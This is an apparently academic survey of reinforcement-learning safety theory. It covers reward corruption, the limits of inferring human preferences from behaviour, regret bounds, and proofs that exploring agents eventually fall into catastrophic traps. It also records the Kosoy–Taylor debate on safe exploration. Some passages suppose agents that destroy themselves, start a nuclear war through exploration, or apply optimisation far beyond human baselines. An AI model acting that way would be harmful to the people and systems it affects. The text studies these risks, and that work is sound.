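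If richer feedback is not available, the agent can use quantilization. In the version that Everitt and colleagues study, it visits all states and then chooses one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one that looks best. Suppose one state in a thousand is corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. By the assumption that high rewards are common, at least 32 states lie above it, so the chance of choosing the corrupt one is about 3%. The agent's expected true reward is then at least about 0.94. For q corrupt states out of N, the general bound on average regret per step is

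1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

This gives 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 for 1% and 0.53 for 10%. Unlike the regret under decoupled feedback, it does not shrink with time. Random choice helps because an agent seeking the highest observed reward would tend to pick a corrupt state. Adding a little noise to an ordinary agent's choices is not enough, since many different actions may lead to the same corrupt state.

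All of these guarantees assume a world without traps. In both methods, the agent first explores until it has seen every state, which would be dangerous in a chemical plant. Everitt and colleagues show what is required to learn the reward when exploration is safe. An agent that knows neither its true reward nor where the traps are needs assumptions about both.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

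An agent can also learn a goal by watching people pursue it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. This would be fairly straightforward if people always chose the best available action, but they make mistakes, many of them systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether an observer can infer a person's preferences and irrationality at the same time.

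The model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's full policy π and how the environment works, so further observation would add nothing. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

The first result holds because a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy π will turn any reward function into π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. By the theorem on corrupt rewards, an agent that tries to help a person whose preferences it must infer from behaviour alone can face at least half of the maximum regret, whatever it does.

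Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward does not change any choice, so it does not matter which version the observer infers. When several goals call for the same actions in one setting, the observer can watch a rational person in other settings to tell the goals apart. If the person's rationality is also unknown, watching more settings may not help. Asking the person does not help either if the policy already includes how they answer questions, because the observer still has to decide how far to believe the answers.

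Favouring simple hypotheses often makes learning possible despite no-free-lunch theorems, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this fails for inferring preferences from behaviour. Suppose Anna sets her alarm every evening for six the next morning, then turns it off when it rings and sleeps until eight. Most people would say that she wants to get up early and is weak-willed at six. The following pairs of preferences and decision-making processes fit her behaviour just as well.

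| Pair | What Anna wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing; all outcomes have reward 0 | Does what she does regardless of reward |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does at each moment | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Fully anti-rational | To avoid exactly what she does | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Sign-flipped | The opposite of what she is usually thought to want | As her usual planner would for the opposite goal |

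Mindermann and Armstrong call the first three pairs degenerate and argue that they are simple. A short program can recover Anna's policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Short programs can also turn the policy into each degenerate pair, so none of these is much more complex than the policy. All three are therefore close to the minimum complexity for a compatible pair. The sign-flipped pair is about as complex as the ordinary one, because a program needs only two minus signs to turn one into the other.

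These results hold for any programming language in which the conversions are short. One could invent a language that encodes the ordinary account of Anna in a single symbol, but choosing that language would require already knowing the ordinary account.

### Could Occam's razor still be enough?

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that the ordinary account is more complex. This matters because small differences in complexity have large effects under a simplicity prior. A pair that is 20 bits simpler is about a million times more probable, so two pairs can have "comparable" complexity and very different probabilities.

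They support the conjecture by pointing out how much detail a full account of human irrationality would need. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to state the size of every such bias in every situation. Judgements about rationality also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. Such an account therefore seems to contain information that is not in the behaviour, which makes it longer.

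Physics offers a counterexample to this style of reasoning. From a complete record of the universe, one can construct a "law" that simply lists every event and ignores the initial conditions. By the same two steps, this law is close to the minimum complexity, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. Ordinary laws together with initial conditions are probably the shortest description of the record. The shortest description of human behaviour may similarly involve what people want and the mistakes they make. In that case the ordinary account would be simpler than the degenerate ones, and the conjecture would be false. Nobody has settled this question, and calculation cannot settle it because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

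The problem posed by the sign-flipped pair does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the ordinary account is three bits shorter than its opposite, the odds in its favour are only eight to one, and observing more behaviour cannot improve them. An agent that acts on the more likely account then has a one-in-nine chance of working directly against the person it serves.

Kosoy disagrees with the overall conclusion. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy concedes that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, but argues that one can still identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. Kosoy's proposals for learning values do this by comparing how complex a goal is with how rarely a randomly drawn policy would achieve it as well as the person does.

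Suppose a goal takes 100 bits to describe and only one random policy in 2³⁰⁰ would serve it as well as the person's behaviour does. The goal then scores 300 − 100 = 200 bits. The goal of doing exactly what the person does is also very hard to achieve by chance, but its description takes up about as many bits as its rarity adds, so its score is near zero. A goal that is indifferent between all outcomes scores nothing, because every policy serves it equally well. The opposite of the first goal scores even lower, since nearly any random policy would serve it better than the person does.

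This breaks the tie, including the one between a goal and its opposite, by requiring that people be much better than chance at getting what they want. If that requirement is part of what it means to have a goal, behaviour is enough to infer goals, but if it is an extra assumption about people, Mindermann and Armstrong are right that behaviour is not enough. The difference matters in practice for someone like Anna. If she never gets up at six, a method that selects goals people are good at achieving may well identify sleep as what she wants.

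### What has to come from outside the data

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires what Mindermann and Armstrong call "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, although the theorem applies to them too. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share such assumptions and did not learn them from observation. A designer could try to find a small set of these assumptions and learn the rest from data. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that people choose well apart from random noise, is too strong because it leads the learner to mistake systematic biases for preferences.

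The theorems also differ in what happens when the assumption is wrong. A baker with a bad model of an oven burns some loaves and can then replace the model. Wrong assumptions about rewards or preferences are harder to notice or repair.

| Theorem | What someone has to supply | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wolpert; Wolpert and Macready | A prior or model that favours some problems over others | Errors show it, and the learner can change its model |
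| Two buttons | Knowledge of which action is safe, or of a safe test | The first loss shows it, too late |
| Everitt and colleagues | Trustworthy sources of reward, or a limit on how many are corrupt | The observed rewards may never show it |
| Mindermann and Armstrong | Assumptions that connect behaviour with preferences | No behaviour can show it |

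## Guarantees that assume mistakes can be repaired

Many theorems avoid the problem of traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others assume that the world resets at regular intervals. Some allow traps, but the agent's performance is measured only from the situation it has reached, so damage it has already done doesn't count. Each approach makes strong guarantees possible, but none protects an agent that may meet a trap.

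### Worlds in which every state can be reached again

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy has a positive probability of getting from the first to the second. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this standard definition and notes that it is equivalent to having a finite diameter. The diameter D measures how long a return can take. For each pair of states, one finds the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages:

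D = max over s ≠ s′ of (min over policies of E[steps from s to s′])

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter to analyse an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm knows the number of states S and the number of actions A, but it needs no knowledge of D. They do not discount rewards. Regret after T steps is Tρ* minus the rewards collected, where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve. In a communicating MDP, ρ* is the same for every starting state, so nothing the agent does can lower it. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T > 1,

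regret ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

The right-hand side grows more slowly than T, so regret per step goes to zero for any finite D. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T, and the bound is uninformative until T is large enough to exceed it.

To see how long that takes, suppose the pump is either running or stopped and has three settings, one of which stops it at once. A mechanic restarts a stopped pump with probability 1/D at each step, so a repair takes D steps on average and the diameter is D. For δ = 0.01, the bound gives the following.

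| Average repair time D | Steps before the bound falls below T | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 million | 1 year |
| 100 | 3.7 billion | 117 years |
| 1,000 | 440 billion | 14,000 years |
| 10,000 | 50 trillion | 1.6 million years |
| No repair | Never | Never |

UCRL2 would probably do far better than this on such a simple pump, but no algorithm can guarantee regret that doesn't depend on the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm, if S and A are at least 10 and D and T are large enough, there is an MDP with diameter D in which expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). Later work has narrowed the gap between this lower bound and UCRL2's upper bound. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a regret bound for a variant of UCRL2. The bound grows with √D instead of D, so a diameter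 100 times larger makes it only 10 times larger. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes that mistakes can be repaired. It studies very long horizons, where regret can grow as slowly as log T, and its simple bound on the coefficient of log T grows with D³.

The proof for UCRL2 uses the diameter D to limit how much reward an agent can lose by being in a bad state. The agent can reach a better state within D steps on average and then act as it would have acted there, so its total future reward is lower by at most D. This argument fails when a pump can crack permanently, because the difference in total reward between a running pump and a cracked one grows with the horizon.

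The diameter is also infinite when the model includes a state the agent can never reach. Such a state is harmless, but it still makes learning harder. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers an example whose diameter is 1/ε when ε > 0 and infinite when ε = 0. It shows that an efficient algorithm, meaning one whose regret becomes sublinear after a polynomial number of steps, cannot have logarithmic regret at ε = 0 without prior knowledge.

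### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

UCRL2 follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, assuming the best about anything the agent has not yet tried often enough. The algorithm estimates the reward and the transition probabilities of each action in each state, with margins of error that shrink as it gathers data. It treats every MDP within these margins as plausible, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recalculates once it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state.

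As long as the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the optimistic forecast is at least about as high as ρ*. A policy that earns as much as forecast therefore incurs no regret, and one that earns less gives the agent data that will correct the forecast. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) describes the benefit of optimism as quickly learning about poor actions in order to avoid them in future. This works well in a communicating MDP, because the agent can return from wherever a poor action leads and use what it has learned.

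Where there are traps, the same principle leads the agent into them. Recall the pumps that earn 0.5 per step at the normal setting, and whose maximum setting either earns 1 or cracks the casing. After N trials of a setting, UCRL2's margin for its reward at step t is

√(7 · log(2SAt/δ) / (2N)).

With two states, two settings and δ = 0.01, the margin after 256 steps at the normal setting is about 0.41. The normal setting can then be worth at most 0.91 per step, while the untried maximum setting could still be worth 1, so UCRL2 tries the maximum setting if it has not already done so. It would do this whether one pump in a hundred is weak or ninety-nine are, because it has no prior over how common weak pumps are. If the pump is weak, the result corrects the estimate as intended, but the agent can no longer use the correction.

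In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write that agents designed for sublinear regret in trap-free MDPs are well known to fall into traps in environments that have them. They compare the assumption that there are no traps with the common assumption that noise in the data follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

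### The password game

Even without traps, a simple environment can take very long to learn. In prediction, a learner with a simplicity prior makes at most K errors if the truth takes K bits to describe. For agents in communicating environments, one might hope for a similar bound, such as

regret ≤ constant · Kᵃ · Dᵇ · Tᶜ, with c < 1,

possibly with logarithmic factors. Kosoy's password game, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, shows that no such bound is possible.

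Suppose the password has three bits, say 101, and the agent enters one bit per step at a terminal. If the bits are right, an account opens, which earns 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps entering 0. If they are wrong, the terminal clears and the agent can start again. All other states earn 0. There are eight states: the empty terminal, two one-bit entries, four two-bit entries and the open account. None of them is a trap. The longest of the shortest routes between states goes from a wrong first bit to the open account. The agent needs two steps to clear the terminal and three to enter the password, so the diameter is 5.

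A failed attempt rules out only one of the eight passwords, so the agent needs 4.5 attempts on average, or 13.5 steps. Each additional password bit adds about one bit to the description and two steps to the diameter, but doubles the number of passwords.

| Password length | Diameter | States | Average steps to open the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 5 | 8 | 13.5 |
| 10 bits | 19 | 1,024 | 5,125 |
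| 20 bits | 39 | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| 40 bits | 79 | about 1.1 trillion | about 22 trillion |

With 40 bits and a horizon of 22 trillion steps, K · D · √T is about 15 billion. But the agent has time to try only half the passwords, and its average regret is about 16 trillion. A bound with higher powers of K and D would allow more regret, but it would also fail for a long enough password, because the time needed to find it grows exponentially with its length. The UCRL2 bound still holds because it includes the number of states, which also doubles with each bit.

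Kosoy thinks the problem lies in the guarantee rather than the agent. The password is random, so nobody could find it except by trying, and it seems unfair to compare the agent with a policy that already knows it. Kosoy proposes dividing the description of an environment into a structured part and a random part, and letting regret grow exponentially only with the random part. Kosoy hopes this is possible, but it has not yet been proved. In a related setting, Ronca and De Giacomo avoid the difficulty by assuming that random actions reach every state with high probability. Kosoy considers this assumption too narrow in general.

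### Episodes with resets

In episodic reinforcement learning, the environment returns to a starting state after every H steps. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference between the best expected total reward for an episode and the agent's own. A trap lasts only until the episode ends, so falling into one adds at most H to the regret.

This solves the two-button problem. If the agent presses the wrong button in the first episode, it presses the other one in every later episode. With 100 steps per episode, it loses at most 100 in reward over a million steps. For finite MDPs in general, *Minimax Regret Bounds For Reinforcement Learning* gives a regret bound of order √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound and holds when T ≥ H³S³A and SA ≥ H. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, these conditions hold from 32 million steps, where √(HSAT)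 is 160,000, or 0.5% of the steps. The diameter does not appear in the bound because the reset brings the agent back after every episode.

Resets are easy in a board game or a simulator, but someone has to replace a real pump whenever the agent cracks the casing, and a patient or a town may be impossible to replace. For the pump, regret includes only the lost water, not the price of a new pump. If only one of a thousand buttons is harmless, an agent that tries them in turn destroys about 500 pumps on average before it finds the right one, yet its regret per step still goes to zero.

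A reset also has to be complete. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that other agents have memories, which make the environment irreversible if nothing can erase them. If something can erase them, the usual theory fails in other ways. A customer cheated in one episode, for example, will remember it in the next, so the theorem no longer applies. The agent also has no incentive to avoid this harm, because each episode's policy is optimized only for the reward up to that episode's end.

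### Regret from wherever the agent has put itself

Traps can also stay in the environment if the guarantee changes what it compares. Instead of comparing the agent with the best policy from the first step, one can compare the two at each state sₜ that the agent actually reaches, and add up the differences:

relative regret = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − V^π(sₜ)]

Here V* is the value of acting optimally from that state onwards, and V^π is the value of continuing with the agent's policy π. Jaksch and colleagues contrast their measure with one of this type, which Strehl and Littman used for discounted rewards. In their extreme case, γ = 0, an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward has no relative regret, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards.

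With traps, the difference between the two measures can be as large as the horizon. An agent that presses the bad button has a relative regret of 1 for that step, because it gets a value of 0 when it could have had 1. After that, even the best policy from there gets 0, so the agent adds no more relative regret. After a million steps its ordinary regret is about a million, while its relative regret is still 1.

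Relative regret can be lower for the agent that does more damage. A cautious agent might spend 400 steps learning to run a plant, with a policy that falls short of the best by 0.01 at each step, and then run it perfectly. Its relative regret is 4. An agent that destroys the plant on the first step has a relative regret of at most 1.

The same problem affects probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees, which are also common. In reinforcement learning, these typically limit the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than some ε worse than the best policy from its current state. A fatal mistake can count as a single bad step. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) thought this weakness was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments where some mistakes cannot be undone.

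There is still a reasonable case for such measures. No agent can have a useful regret bound across environments with many different traps, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) argues that we can at least require an agent to make the best of its situation. An agent that meets this requirement learns well but may still be unsafe.

### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter wanted a standard that would apply to all computable environments, including those with traps and those that are not MDPs. They defined two versions of asymptotic optimality. Let V*(hₙ) and V^π(hₙ) be the values of the best policy and of the agent's policy after the history hₙ that the agent has produced by step n. In every environment of the class,

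- a strongly asymptotically optimal agent satisfies V*(hₙ) − V^π(hₙ) → 0 as n → ∞
- a weakly asymptotically optimal agent needs only the average of these differences over the first n steps to go to 0.

An agent that meets the weak standard can make serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of steps on which it makes them approaches zero. The agent with the cracked pump counts as optimal under both versions.

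Even asymptotic optimality is difficult to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. In their proof, "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" earns 0, so the agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never discovers this because it never chooses "down" for long enough. They also showed that any weakly asymptotically optimal deterministic policy must be uncomputable. If the planning horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, such a policy may not exist.

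With ordinary discounting, however, they constructed an uncomputable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. It usually follows the best policy for the first environment on its list that fits the history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it begins a burst of about log n random actions. It therefore explores in only about 100 of the first million steps, but it never stops exploring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* proves that a later agent, Inq, meets even the strong standard by using partly random exploration, provided its planning horizon stays bounded.

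### Why such agents eventually try everything

Never ruling out further exploration is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those with random outcomes, will be destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1.

The "No Heaven" assumption is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1 in the true environment, whatever the agent does. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step over its planning horizon.

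The theorem covers any event E. E is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy, followed for k steps, would cause E with probability greater than some fixed ε. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1, either E happens or it stops being accessible in this sense. For a weakly optimal agent, the result is slightly weaker because it only covers situations that recur in a positive share of all steps. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point from which it could not reliably destroy itself even if it tried. E could also be the flooding of a town below a dam that the agent controls.

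The central step in the proof is a "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose an agent controls a pump that earns 0.5 per step at the normal setting, and it tries the maximum setting 1,000 times and then never again. Another computable environment is identical except that the 1,001st try brings a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent never makes that try, so it can't distinguish the two environments and behaves the same way in both. In the second, it never gets the higher reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of tries and any computable sequence of actions, so an asymptotically optimal agent must try every such sequence infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring.

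Repeated tries then lead to the agent's destruction. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 37% after 100 tries and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

The theorem doesn't specify when this happens. An agent that explored as slowly as Lattimore and Hutter's would almost certainly press a single fatal button early on. An accident that required 20 particular presses in a row would take about a million bursts of random exploration. The expected number of bursts by step n is only about log n, so random exploration alone could take something like e^1,000,000 steps to cause the accident.

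"Incapacitated" is also broad enough to cover an agent whose owners had removed every dangerous option, which might be an excellent outcome. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word would be odd for a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but they defend it for advanced agents in the real world, which would lose a great deal of ordinary ability if they lost every means of self-destruction. Similarly, a person forbidden even to hold a pen would be safer but could do much less.

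The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and the Thompson sampling agent that Leike and colleagues studied, try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails. An agent built to recognise when it is promised near-maximal reward forever could stop exploring, but its policy would then basically stop changing.

The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI, because such an agent is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, a safe action earns 0.5 per step, while a second action earns 0 per step until some unknown date and 1 per step from then on. The agent's prior gives a probability of 1/2 that the date never comes and 1/4 that it has already come. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start, and returning to the safe action if the try earns 0, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never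 trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that the date will ever come falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stay with the safe action.

The agent may miss a reward of 1 per step forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring when there is no safe way to find out what an action does. One of the three recalls being bothered as a child that he could never safely test whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. But a Bayesian agent's prior determines when it stops exploring. They instead propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

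## Whether the real world is forgiving enough to learn in

People have survived hundreds of thousands of years of exploring the world without a mentor who already knew where the traps were. The worst-case theorems give no reason to expect this. The real world may have some property that makes it safer to learn in than the worst case, and a safety theorem could assume that property. Vanessa Kosoy suggested several candidates in 2018, in an early outline of the learning-theoretic agenda and in an exchange of comments with Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Taylor rejected most of them, but the two came to agree on part of the answer.

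Kosoy wanted such an assumption for a theory of intelligence as well as for safety. Human brains evolved in a narrow range of prehistoric conditions and later got people to the moon, so intelligence seems to work in a wide range of environments. No algorithm does well in every possible environment, so a theory of intelligence has to explain what the ones where it works have in common.

### Human lives as episodes

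Kosoy's first hypothesis is that humanity avoids traps mainly because it lives in a favourable environment and, on some level, knows this. One person or a small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try the same unusual policy at once. History then roughly resembles episodic reinforcement learning, with each human life as an episode. Someone who eats a deadly mushroom cannot recover, but the neighbours can learn from the death. A village of 1,000 people might lose one person, or 0.1% of its population, in learning to avoid that mushroom.

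The analogy depends on each mistake affecting only the episode in which it happens. But the next generation inherits a cleared forest or a poisoned river, and a mistake that kills everyone ends all the episodes at once. Kosoy remarked that the hypothesis is a bad sign for humanity's chances of surviving AI, but later described this as very speculative.

Taylor objected that people avoid large traps by thinking. Her examples were CFCs (refrigerants and spray gases that damaged the ozone layer) and mutually assured destruction (the threat of retaliation that has deterred nuclear war). Nobody is born with the scientific and political knowledge needed to handle CFCs or could discover it alone in a lifetime. Kosoy saw no conflict, since each generation uses what earlier ones learned. Taylor replied that if human lives were a learner's episodes, people would be born with the relevant knowledge.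 She argued that history consists of building models, summarising data and communicating across time.

This disagreement is partly about words, because Kosoy uses "reinforcement learning" for anything designed to perform well in an environment it does not fully know, which includes reasoning from a model. The history of CFCs gives each side some support. Kosoy pointed out that CFCs gave no small group an easy way to destroy humanity, and believed that governments acted only after some damage was apparent. But the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFC sprays in the late 1970s, before anyone had observed ozone loss, because of a theory that two chemists had published in 1974. This is the kind of reasoning Taylor had in mind. The worldwide agreement to cut CFCs, the Montreal Protocol, came only in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, but still in time to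 limit the harm. Nuclear war fits Taylor's argument better, because people had to learn to avoid a full-scale war without first going through one.

### Exploring one layer at a time

Kosoy's second proposal allows for dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. It treats evolution, humanity, and the individual or small group as a sequence of learners, with artificial general intelligence perhaps next. Each inherits what the previous one learned and optimises harder. In general terms, let A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on be learning algorithms of increasing power. The environment is favourable if

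- A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step
- after A₀ has run for T₀ steps, with ε₀T₀ much smaller than 1, A₁ can use its observations and falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁
- the same holds for A₂ after A₁ has run, and so on.

Suppose A₀ has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap at each step. It can then gather data for 10,000 steps at a total risk of about 1%. The more powerful A₁ can reach places that A₀ could not, but by then it has learned enough about them to avoid most of the traps there.

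A small risk at each stage is not enough to make a long sequence safe. With a risk of 1% per stage, the chance of getting through 100 stages is 37%, and the chance of getting through 500 is below 1%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves at every stage, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Exploring safely forever therefore requires each stage to be safer than the last by a sufficient margin, even as the learners become more powerful.

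Knowledge from one layer can inform the next, as with nuclear weapons. People learned what a single bomb does from tests and the destruction of two cities, and could then infer what thousands would do. In Kosoy's account, this knowledge is why people can explore the present layer without starting a nuclear war. Taylor was sure that people cannot fully explore their present layer, because that would include starting wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. She also saw no need for a long sequence of learners, arguing that once the process has produced something that can think, it should steer by thinking and not by trial and error alone.

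Kosoy argues from evolution that the world is forgiving enough to learn in. In billions of years, evolution has never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth, and Kosoy thinks the only plausible explanation is that "it's hard to cause a lot of destruction". Taylor replied that most species have gone extinct, and that she would not accept the death of 99% of humanity even if the survivors could rebuild. Foreseeable technology could cause losses on that scale.

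The longer a record without catastrophe, the lower the yearly risk it can rule out. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years. If the chance of extinction had been above 1 in 100,000 every year, the probability of surviving that long would have been below 5%. Rival nuclear powers have avoided a nuclear exchange for less than 80 years, so the same calculation rules out only yearly chances of about 4% or more. At 4% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for another century is less than 2%. Even the longer record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to examine the record of a planet where life had died out.

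A new layer can also arrive before the old learner knows anything useful about it. This has happened to animals whose surroundings people have changed quickly. Responses that evolved in the old environment can be exactly wrong in the new one. Many animals cope well, but *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes others that approach or even prefer dangerous or toxic options. Biologists call these situations evolutionary traps, and animals can sometimes, but not always, learn to escape them.

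### A prior that favours learnable worlds

The exchange also covered agents that do not know which environment they are in. In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, such an agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Kosoy cited this method to show that reinforcement learning is more than trial and error, since an agent that already knows an action is bad need not try it.

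Taylor asked what happens if the agent gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. The agent then has a 5% chance of starting a war in each learning period. If nothing changes its beliefs, the chance that it has started one passes 50% after 14 periods and reaches 90% after 45.

Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first. The agent starts with a policy of avoiding war, because it considers war more likely to be bad, and this policy would lose value quickly if the pro-war hypothesis were true. The agent would then be discarding the hypothesis because of that hypothetical loss, which is not evidence that the hypothesis is false.

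Kosoy proposed an "optimistic" prior that works in a similar way. Writing μ for an environment, one can state it as

ξ(μ) = ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β · regret(μ)) / Z.

Here ξ₀ is an unbiased universal prior and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The regret is what the agent loses in μ by following a slightly randomised version of the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ. The parameter β controls how strongly the prior favours environments in which the agent does well. The amount of randomness controls how many errors the agent must be able to recover from in those environments. The formula defines the prior ξ through the regret of a policy that itself depends on ξ, so ξ must be a fixed point of the formula.

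Optimism is partly meant to overcome what Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that thinks lifting its left arm might send it to hell never lifts the arm, and so never learns that lifting it is harmless. Suppose keeping the arm down earns a reward of 0.95 per step, while lifting it earns 1 per step forever if it is harmless and 0 forever if it is fatal. If the unbiased prior gives a 10% chance that lifting is fatal, lifting has an expected reward of only 0.9 per step, so the agent keeps its arm down. With β = 5 and negligible randomness, the formula has two stable solutions.

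| Policy | Regret if lifting is harmless | Regret if lifting is fatal | Chance that lifting is fatal under the optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the arm down | 0.05 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Lift the arm | 0 | 0.95 | 0.1% |

Each policy is optimal for the prior it produces, so the formula alone does not remove the paranoia, and in the first solution it makes the agent slightly more paranoid. Kosoy suggested that one might keep only the Pareto-efficient solutions. Here that leaves the second, because its expected regret is lower. The agent then lifts its arm and considers the danger about a hundred times less likely than it was under the unbiased prior, although it has observed nothing.

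In the two-button problem, the same value of β makes an agent that always presses A more than 99% sure that A is the good button, and an agent that always presses B equally sure of B. Pareto efficiency gives no basis for choosing between these two solutions, although one of the two agents loses everything in the real environment.

Taylor called the proposal a hack because the agent would expect things to go well for it in some general, magical way, without knowing how the world works. She compared this to assuming that things end up lower than expected, without having a theory of gravity.

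Kosoy thought that some optimism might nevertheless be part of rationality, and that optimism had a good record. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. As far as Kosoy knew, serious worries about physics experiments began with the Manhattan Project, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, or later with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. By then physicists knew enough to point to specific dangers.

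One explanation for some of this record is that early experimenters with electricity stayed within the range of what nature was already doing. Lightning had released far more electricity than they could, and the Earth had survived it. This is a much more specific reason for confidence than general optimism.

### What limits the damage

Taylor offered her own list of features that make many traps avoidable. Physical laws are the same everywhere, so what someone learns in one laboratory holds in the next. They are also local, and an action's predictable effects usually stay nearby and fade, often into heat. Small causes can have large effects far away, as when a butterfly changes the weather, but people usually cannot predict those effects and can treat them as noise. In the long run, an earthquake's many immediate effects amount to a certain loss of health and production.

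Some systems turn small changes into large, predictable effects, as when a single wrong digit crashes a computer. But agents often build and maintain such systems, and at least some agents can understand how they work. Small things can also serve as models for large ones, as a city can for a nation. If many copies of an agent try different strategies, the successful ones can take over the resources of those that fail. Parents make a child's surroundings safe, and whoever builds an AI system can similarly give it a prior they expect to make it useful.

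Kosoy found these principles reasonable and combined the ones about locality, fading effects and multiple agents into a single assumption that, for the human species as a whole, the environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power". This is a looser form of the assumption behind guarantees for communicating MDPs. Physics is not reversible on a large scale, since disorder increases overall, but the sun will keep supplying energy for repairs for a long time. Kosoy also considered allowing permanent damage if it stays local and there is enough room elsewhere.

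Kosoy probably used "optimization power" to mean how far a policy departs from some baseline, perhaps also accounting for computational complexity. Suppose the baseline is ordinary human behaviour, with a one-in-a-million chance of irreversible disaster over some period. If an agent's policy makes no course of events more than 100 times as likely as the baseline does, its chance of causing disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. Quantilization relies on this reasoning, and choosing from the best-rated 1% of baseline behaviour gives the factor of 100. At a factor of a million, the upper bound on the probability of disaster is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

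An unusually capable agent is useful largely because it does things that people would almost never do, and the better it is at this, the less protection the assumption gives. It may also be good at building systems whose effects do not fade, such as an organism that copies itself. A single agent running in many places could coordinate on an unusual policy far more easily than many people can, which removes one of the safeguards in Kosoy's first hypothesis. A clean record under human control is therefore evidence about behaviour close to that baseline, but it provides little evidence of how the world would respond to much stronger optimisation.

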